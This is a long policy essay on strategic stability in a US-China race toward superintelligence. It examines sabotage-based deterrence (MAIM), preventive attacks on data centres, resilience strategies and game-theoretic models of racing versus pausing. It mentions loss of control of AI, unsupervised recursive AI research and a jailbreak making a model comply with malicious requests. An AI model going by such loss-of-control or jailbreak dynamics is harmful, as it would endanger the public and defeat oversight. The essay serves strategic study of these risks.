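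Governments will have to choose before anyone knows whether the ability to retaliate would survive. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, yet he estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper by Hinton, Bengio and others warns that the mere prospect of a decisive advantage could provoke an international conflict. In their RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the same expectation. A false belief that a decisive advantage is attainable could therefore lead to a war that a correct estimate would have prevented.

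## What could stand in for the second strike in AI

A laggard could not retaliate once its rival had a decisive strategic advantage, so a government that fears such an advantage needs a deterrent other than a second strike. Analysts have proposed that the laggard could either threaten to sabotage the leader's AI project before it succeeds or prepare to survive the leader's success.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

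In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They were arguing partly against the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. In their view, a rival's rush to superintelligence threatens other states either way, because a rival that loses control of its AI endangers every country and one that keeps control can dominate the others. They conclude that a great power will disable such a project before it is finished, and that a government that expects this will not attempt one.

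Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They think a state that did this at full speed would probably lose control of the result. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton told Oppenheimer that the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments racing for superintelligence might accept a risk of more than 10 percent.

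*Superintelligence Strategy* calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the "default" on the grounds that it would arise without a treaty. Intelligence agencies can already spy on AI companies, and nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. The paper also recommends that governments deliberately preserve this condition.

The threat deters only if each state can see how close its rival is, halt the rival's project, convince the rival that it would do so, and keep the clash from growing into a war. Critics have challenged all four conditions, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied to them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025).

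### Seeing a rival's progress

Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, so a nuclear state usually knows when it is under attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equivalent of a launch. The leader can add chips and train slightly larger models every few months, and no single step would clearly justify an attack. Even a recursion may begin gradually. Anthropic's AI does a growing share of the company's research with little supervision, and it is hard to say what share a rival should treat as the start of a recursion.

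Spies can count chips and data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that these may be poor evidence of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

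Suppose the rival has a 5 percent chance of making a bid for dominance in any year. The intelligence agency notices 90 percent of real bids, but it also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. In 1,000 years it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so after an alarm the chance of a real bid would be about 32 percent. If the government rates subjection as a loss of 100 and the consequences of sabotage as a loss of 20, it should sabotage the rival's project whenever that chance is above 20 percent. It would therefore act on every alarm, and would sabotage a harmless project about twice as often as a dangerous one.

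The rival can foresee this. According to the AI Frontiers article, each side might then attack because it expects the other to, even if neither is close to superintelligence. This is the same problem as Schelling's man on the stairs, except that the attack would be sabotage instead of a shooting.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging governments to discuss red lines and accept inspections. They are right that a government afraid of subjection would consider sabotage under any doctrine. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to get better at disrupting AI projects through cyberattacks, so that they need not use missiles, and making sabotage less destructive would make it more tempting. If cyberattacks cut the loss from sabotage from 20 to 5, the government should act on a 5 percent chance,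 which in this example is the chance before the agency has found anything.

Inspections would be more useful. If they reduced false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent of the years without a bid, about five alarms in six would be real. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to check for hidden missiles. They suggest that AI systems could examine a data centre's work and report only whether it followed the rules, without revealing its secrets to human inspectors. The AI Frontiers article objects that this technology does not yet exist and may come too late.

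Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a related obstacle in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. Military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. This would help a rival identify AI weapons but do little to reveal a recursion, which looks like civilian research until it produces something dangerous.

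A government also needs time to act on what it sees. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections. Even months could be too short. If AI made the leader's research ten times as fast, as in the earlier example, a laggard that started six months behind and took three months to notice, decide and act would end up 33 months of ordinary progress behind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could agree on an earlier red line, but that would restrict a larger amount of ordinary research.

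They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. However, a government that attacks a power grid knows it is doing something hostile, whereas a company that trains a larger model may not realise that it is approaching anyone's red line.

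### Stopping a project and being believed

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state at all. Such a state would lose its project whether it gave it up or pressed on and was sabotaged, so it would have little to lose by trying.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the leader and giving up the attempt is worth 20, because the balance of power continues. If the leader presses on and sabotage stops it, it gets 10, since it has wasted its investment. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, pressing on is worth 100 − 90*s* on average, so the leader gives up only if *s* is above about 89 percent. If failure instead meant nuclear retaliation, which the leader rated as a loss of 1,000, a chance of about 7.3 percent would be enough to make it give up.

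| Outcome if the bid fails | Value of a failed bid | Value of holding back | Chance of failure needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | −1,000 | 20 | 7% |
| Loss of the project | 10 | 20 | 89% |
| Loss of the project, when holding back would have kept most AI work | 10 | 50 | 56% |

The last row is close to the reply from Hendrycks and Khoja. They want states to tie the threat to especially risky activities such as recursion, so that a state can avoid sabotage by choosing a safer path and still have something to lose. MAIM could then be useful even if it did not stop AI development, because a rival that wanted to press on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. This reply works well if the rival expects only a moderate gain from dominance. If dominance were worth 1,000 instead of 100, with holding back still worth 50, sabotage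 would have to succeed about 96 percent of the time to deter it.

The critics doubt that sabotage is reliable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced models require huge data centres that are hard to move underground, that most AI companies have lax security, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. The two claims are partly about different goals, since crippling a whole country's AI industry would be very hard, but delaying its leading project for some months might not be. But Wildeford and Delaney note that companies could rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere.

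A threat must also be believable. In 2018 an official American review of nuclear policy suggested that the United States might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think that Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk a nuclear war. They add that governments regard training AI models as legitimate and bombing data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that attitudes can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage coercive, but Hendrycks and Khoja regard pursuing total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence.

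Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on how close the danger is. They call MAIM preemptive, but sabotaging a model still in training would usually be preventive, because the rival would not yet be about to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not. Other governments would probably accept sabotage as self-defence only if they too believed that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage.

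Delaney later put the chance of the whole sequence at about 25 percent. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a chance of about 60 percent that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. He notes that the last two steps affect each other, because China is more likely to act if it expects the United States to back down.

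The word "mutual" in MAIM is also misleading when one state is far behind. The leader can threaten to sabotage the laggard's AI in return, but the laggard may gladly give up its weak programme if the leader loses a strong one. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. The leader must therefore threaten something other than the laggard's AI, which raises the risk of a wider war.

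### Keeping the clash limited

To contain the conflict, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear in advance how they would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Delaney thinks a gradual series of attacks could show the United States what China would not tolerate and leave time to negotiate.

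But covert sabotage is a poor way to send a message. A company whose training run fails may not know whether an enemy or an ordinary fault caused the failure, in which case it learns nothing about anyone's limits. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of losing the project deters in any case. They are right about the risk of loss, but they also claim that small attacks would show where the limits are, and that requires the victim to know who attacked and why. A victim that knows this may feel obliged to respond.

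Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other so anxiously as to create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. If so, limited sabotage could prevent a war only while governments were confident it would still work.

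### Why hardening has the opposite effect

A submarine's crew can wait until an attack has hit their country before firing, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government relying on sabotage is therefore in much the same position as one with bombers parked in the open, since both must act early or lose the chance.

Hardening missile silos makes a nuclear balance more stable, but hardening data centres would weaken deterrence under MAIM, because each side deters the other by being able to destroy its data centres. Data centres have the role that cities had in assured destruction, so moving one deep underground is like building a missile shield over a capital, which McNamara thought would provoke the other side. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the same parallel with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. They expect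 underground construction to take three to five times as long as usual and the total cost to reach several hundred billion dollars. They also warn that rumours of such a project could alarm a rival.

While the other side waits, a data centre might produce a system that ends that side's ability to threaten it, whereas a city does not become more dangerous. Mutual vulnerability would therefore take more work to maintain in AI than it does with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will give states time and a reason to develop inspections.

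MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. Delaney reasons that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security, because China would then find it harder to see what they were doing. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for strong protection of model weights to keep them from terrorists. It would be difficult to design security that keeps out terrorists but leaves companies open to Chinese intelligence. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that stealing a model's weights could count as sabotage, since it narrows the gap. But theft gives another state the dangerous system, so it does not reduce the risk that someone will lose control of it.

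### Preventing a preventive attack

A leader that does not want to rely on MAIM still has to discourage others from attacking its AI projects. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the options into protecting the projects, threatening retaliation and reassuring rivals.

Protection makes an attack unlikely to succeed, but an attacker may still try if an attempt costs little. Suppose a successful attack on a rival's AI is worth 50 to the attacker. If an attempt costs 40, as a military operation might, it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80 percent. If it costs 1, as a cyberattack might, a chance just over 2 percent is enough. Protection is also expensive, because the leader has to pay for it in advance and an attacker can look for whatever the leader left exposed.

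Threats of retaliation cost less in advance, and Mueller thinks that nuclear and conventional forces probably do deter large attacks on American or Chinese infrastructure. But neither government would use nuclear weapons over a minor act of sabotage, and no one knows exactly how serious an attack would have to be before one did. An attacker that expects to remain hidden may not fear retaliation.

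Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive than attack. Mueller recalls that Japan launched a disastrous war in 1941 partly out of desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI might feel similarly desperate. But an American promise not to use its lead against China would face the commitment problem. Delaney mentions a possible solution, in which the United States builds AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to create models without this rule. He doubts Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself, and China would also need a way to check that the rule was still in force.

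These approaches can conflict. A leader cannot fully protect its AI projects and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival, and preparing to retaliate can look like preparing to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one approach without harming the others, such as spare capacity and a better ability to identify attackers. He also recommends that the leader avoid exaggerating what AI will do for its military power, although he admits that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate to attract investors.

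*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants who thought the first state to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. People playing a game do not face the consequences that real officials would, but the result fits Mueller's view that expectations matter more than the technology itself.

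Mueller also warns against assuming that China wants to attack. China might let American companies do the expensive work, then steal or copy the results and expect to make better use of them. It might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, sabotaging American projects could harm China's own plans.

### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, instead of launching as soon as a warning arrives. Inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities as these evolve. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many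 options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

In the earlier example, a government that rates subjection as a loss of 100 and sabotage as a loss of 20 should attack if it thinks a rival's bid for dominance is more than 20 percent likely. If its own preparations reduced the harm the rival could do from 100 to 30, it should attack only if that likelihood were above 67 percent. The higher threshold makes the situation more stable, and survivable nuclear forces raised it in the same way.

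Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about AI, and keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. Above all, they would prepare their societies to keep running through serious disruption, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for disaster recovery. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it relies mainly on the threat to strike first, whereas peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other.

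Mazarr's case relies on superintelligence arriving gradually. He expects it to emerge in small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and he thinks new discoveries will take years to become weapons or goods. A state would then have time to respond to each new danger. If recursive self-improvement instead produced years of progress in months, many preparations would come too late. He acknowledges that governments might act rashly if they merely believed the change would be sudden.

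His plan also includes being open about intentions while concealing AI facilities. If China and the United States each hid parts of their AI industry, both would find it harder to get the intelligence the plan requires, and false alarms would become more likely.

The main danger in either version is that the leader may become resilient while the laggard does not. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic. A laggard that could survive its rival's success has little reason to care whether the rival's data centres are vulnerable. But if it expected to be subjugated and American data centres were hardened, it would have to choose between open war and giving in. The order in which states prepare therefore matters, and a leader that wants stability has some reason to let its rival become resilient too.

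Resilience may also bring a competitive advantage. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published in July 2026, compares countries by their gains from AI minus their losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gained 10 units a year but lost 6 would do worse than one that gained 8 and lost 2. The paper argues that small advantages in resilience could accumulate until the loser of the initial race overtook the winner. This gives a government a reason to prepare even if it never expects an attack, but the argument depends on the winner not using its early lead to stop the loser from recovering.

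Some threats may be too hard to withstand. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI favours the attacker in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on infrastructure. Vaccines take time to develop, and some power and water systems run for years on unpatched software. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon is more optimistic about attacks by states. He points out that AI would add new ways of hurting another country's population, but the United States and China can already do this with nuclear weapons. Like Goldstein and Salib, he expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, so he sees less reason for extreme measures to stop a rival from developing it first.

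If he is right, the laggard does not need a substitute for the second strike, and resilience mainly has to protect it from lesser harms. But if AI could find submarines and stop the remaining missiles, stronger power grids and better vaccines would not restore the laggard's ability to retaliate. It would also have to protect its nuclear forces before the leader was ready to strike.

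## Does a narrower gap make an AI race safer?

Governments can change the gap between leader and laggard. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to lengthen its lead. A longer lead would give the leader more time to make its AI safe. But it would also give the laggard more reason to fear domination, and so to cut corners on safety, steal the leader's technology or attack. The leader would also be more tempted to use its advantage, because the laggard could do less to resist. The safest gap depends on how large each of these effects is.

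### A lead as a budget for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a lead affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

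A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind losing, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, which gives a scale for measuring leads. If skipping all precautions would let a project finish ten months sooner, a lead of 0.2 equals two months.

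Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. If it goes just below, it wins and gets about *s* − Δ, its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is its enmity toward the leader. Undercutting the leader is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose safety up to Δ/*e* without being undercut, and can take every precaution once its lead is at least as large as the laggard's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

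With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at full enmity and 0.4 at half. In the second case, the laggard gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it undercuts the leader and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win, so it gains nothing by undercutting.

| Lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
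| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The top row is extreme because the race in this model involves no luck. When two teams are exactly level, whichever takes slightly fewer precautions wins, so each keeps undercutting the other until neither takes any. Real projects are less predictable, so taking slightly fewer precautions would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning.

Under the same formula, reassuring the laggard enough to halve its enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. But if a longer lead frightens the laggard, some or all of the benefit can disappear. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4 and the laggard's enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 as a result, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues hold enmity fixed, so their model cannot show whether it would rise that quickly as the lead grows.

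They also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In their model, a team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and a larger µ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking. With two teams, full enmity and µ set at 2, both teams take every precaution if neither knows either team's capability, and no disaster occurs. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know both, because a leader that can see its rival close behind gives up precautions to stay ahead.

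This complicates Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal that states inspect each other's AI projects, because inspections that prove nobody is trying to gain dominance might also reveal how close the race is.

### When would a government pause?

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose any level of safety, but governments usually face a cruder choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and still wins runs no risk of catastrophe.

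Four other quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage. Racing while the other side pauses is worth 0.15 on the same scale.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- The cost of losing control is measured against the benefit of a safe win. A cost of 2 means that the catastrophe would be twice as bad as the win would be good.
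- Uncertainty concerns what it takes to build superintelligence, and so how reliably the stronger state wins.

These quantities determine which of four situations the states end up in. In "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony" both pause. Roussel and colleagues provide formulas for calculating which situation arises for a given gap. The table below assumes that the winner takes everything and that the stronger state wins fairly reliably (an uncertainty of 0.1).

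| Cost of losing control | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

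Roussel and colleagues conclude that a race is most likely near parity. Their formulas also imply that a small lead can be worse than none. When the harm from losing control is 2, two equal states could both pause if they trusted each other. If one has a lead of 0.1, the laggard can overturn it by racing alone, since racing adds 0.15. The leader expects this, so both states race.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 62 percent chance if it pauses while the laggard races, which is high enough that it pauses anyway. The laggard then wins 38 percent of the time and has a 15 percent chance of losing control when it wins, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent when both race. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent. In this model, a long lead makes catastrophe less likely even if the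 laggard never pauses.

The other quantities matter as much as the gap. For two equal states, a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, harm of about 0.8 is enough. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect, because a state that may lose the race anyway gains less by taking risks to win it. A government might therefore improve safety more by convincing its rival that losing would be tolerable than by pulling further ahead.

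The 15 percent figure is a rough estimate based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys involve a lot of uncertainty.

Governments will in any case act on what they believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they used to. Polls have found that 64 percent of Americans want no superintelligence until developers can show it is safe and controllable, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and several governments have since set up AI safety institutes. This is better evidence about researchers and voters than about the two governments that matter most. Roussel and colleagues cite the executive order on AI safety that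 President Biden signed in October 2023, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Trust, and time to respond

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's initial payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. According to Roussel and colleagues, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman instead describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that racing makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, so each state would rather hold back together with its rival than race alone.

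Suppose a state gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should hold back when *p* is above 50 percent. If racing alone were worth only 2, it should hold back when *p* is above one in three. If racing alone were worth more than 4, racing would be better whatever the value of *p*, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. In the first two cases, a state races only because it fears the other will, as in Schelling's account of a first strike.

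Katzke and Futerman conclude that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. That is too strong, because in a trust dilemma a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. In a newsletter, RAND described the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma, but thought that Washington and Beijing could cooperate if they decided that the risks of rushing outweighed the benefits of being first. The two views therefore differ mainly over how governments would weigh a catastrophe against a defeat.

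In all these models, each side chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The firms want to maximise profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

In their model, safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, slower than the firms can advance AI. There is no risk while the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. It generally becomes more likely the further AI gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

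Suppose the two firms are level and their AI is exactly as advanced as safety research can handle. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β until a disaster happens. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without a disaster. Pacing is better for both firms if the risk of disaster from racing, averaged into a single yearly rate, is greater than the growth they give up, (1 − *g*)(α − β). For example, if racing together would raise profits by 30 percent a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, pacing is better for both when the risk of disaster is above 15 percent a year.

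Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither firm would want to depart from. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves nearly as fast as the firms.

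In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, which adds no danger because only the most advanced AI creates risk. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. When the firms are level, they both pause unless they have already gone too far. Firms can therefore be close and still cautious, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a narrower gap made competitors less cautious.

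The two models differ in whether a team can respond in time when a rival speeds up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cuts its precautions far enough wins before anyone can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the rival sees the change and speeds up too, so the gain is brief. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest AI for a time, because a firm that abandons pacing can build a larger lead before the other responds. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

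Openness therefore makes a race more dangerous when competitors have no time to respond and less dangerous when they do. AI development has so far taken years and involved many releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions. The last stage of a very fast acceleration might be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model that covers both stages. Two states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in each period they can comply with an agreement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. Suppose cheating is worth 10 units to a state, and a rival that finds out can impose a loss of 4 units a year until AGI arrives. The threat works if more than two and a half years remain and the rival is certain to find out, or if more than five years remain and the rival has an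 even chance of finding out. When too little time remains, the only effective threats are those that a state could still carry out once AGI exists.

The fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating in the RAND model, but it does not deter a state that cheats only to be first. A state also cannot prove to its rival that it is complying unless it can see what its own AI companies are doing. RAND therefore recommends domestic measures such as registers of computing power and audits of AI facilities, and suggests it may be worth helping a rival set them up.

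### The case for a long lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the case for a large lead. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by enforcing chip controls more strictly, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models and using AI more widely at home. In a close race, it says, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also predicts that talks with China about safety will go better if the United States has a large lead.

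The argument fits Armstrong and colleagues' formula. Suppose taking every precaution would delay a company by 24 months. Against a rival with full enmity, an eight-month lead would let the company take a third of those precautions, a 12-month lead half of them, and a 24-month lead all of them.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also wants a longer lead to gain time. It puts the current lead at about eight months and attributes it to roughly ten times as much computing power. Tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them could raise that computing advantage above a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add about seven months, although that estimate comes from the American AI industry, which would benefit from the protection. In the best case, IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years. American companies could then move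 chips from automated AI research to safety research.

Anthropic supports its case with evidence of weak safeguards in China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that the most capable models be American. But the argument for a long lead depends on a close race making American companies careless, and the figures provide little evidence about that.

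Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, who later proposed MAIM with two others, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". Transformer accepts that some of these people believe what they say. But if companies use the race as a reason to avoid precautions no matter how large the lead is, a longer lead will not make them more careful.

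A lead also helps safety only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and a leader that used all of it this way would end up with no lead. In the future that Anthropic hopes for, however, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing. Anthropic could reply that a country with ten times the computing power can take precautions and extend its lead for a while, but any chips used for safety work are not being used to extend the lead.

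Whether the leader can use its lead to slow down depends on who is in second place. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the lead is the distance between the best team and the next best. If both are American companies a few weeks apart, neither can slow down without losing to the other, even if they are two years ahead of China. The companies would need an agreement among themselves, or a government that slowed them all at once. A long lead over China would remove one objection to such a slowdown.

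Finally, Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state succeeds, though they acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If the leader takes every precaution but the laggard then takes a 15 percent risk to build its own, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 15 percent. To reduce it, the leader would have to use its AI to defend against the laggard's, persuade the laggard to be careful or prevent it from finishing. Even a leader that cares only about safety therefore has a reason to interfere with its rival, and the laggard would find it hard to distinguish such interference from a bid for domination.

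### The case for a close rival

A state can dominate others only if nobody is strong enough to stop it. Delaney thought China was unlikely to lose its independence if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. The same reasoning applies within a country. A company with a rival a few weeks behind cannot keep a powerful ability to itself for long, and neither can a government that controls one company but not the other.

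IFP makes part of this argument, although it favours a longer American lead. It warns that automated research inside one company could open a growing gap between that company's internal models and those available to everyone else. The company might gain great economic power, or a particular advantage in hacking or persuasion. IFP calls this risk speculative but plausible. The risk would be the same if the company's government controlled the models, so IFP's support for a longer national lead depends on trusting American institutions to restrain whoever holds that lead.

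A rival government has no reason to share that trust. Anthropic expects that by 2028 an overwhelming lead would deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. Anthropic presents these as benefits, but the Chinese government would see them as the start of subjection. After the announcement of Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. By most estimates, that model was less than a year ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-year lead would probably cause more alarm.

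Whether a narrower gap is better depends on how bad domination would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose that a close race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and a 2 percent risk that one state comes to dominate the other, while a long lead carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a 20 percent risk of domination. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the close race is better only if domination counts as a loss of more than about 56. An American official might put American domination of China far below that figure and a Chinese official might put it near 100, so they could agree on every probability and still want different gaps.

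A narrower gap also creates problems. A close rival can dominate if it gets ahead, so each government has to guard against a sudden breakthrough by the other. More states and companies would also have dangerous abilities, and so would criminals, who can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights. IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026.

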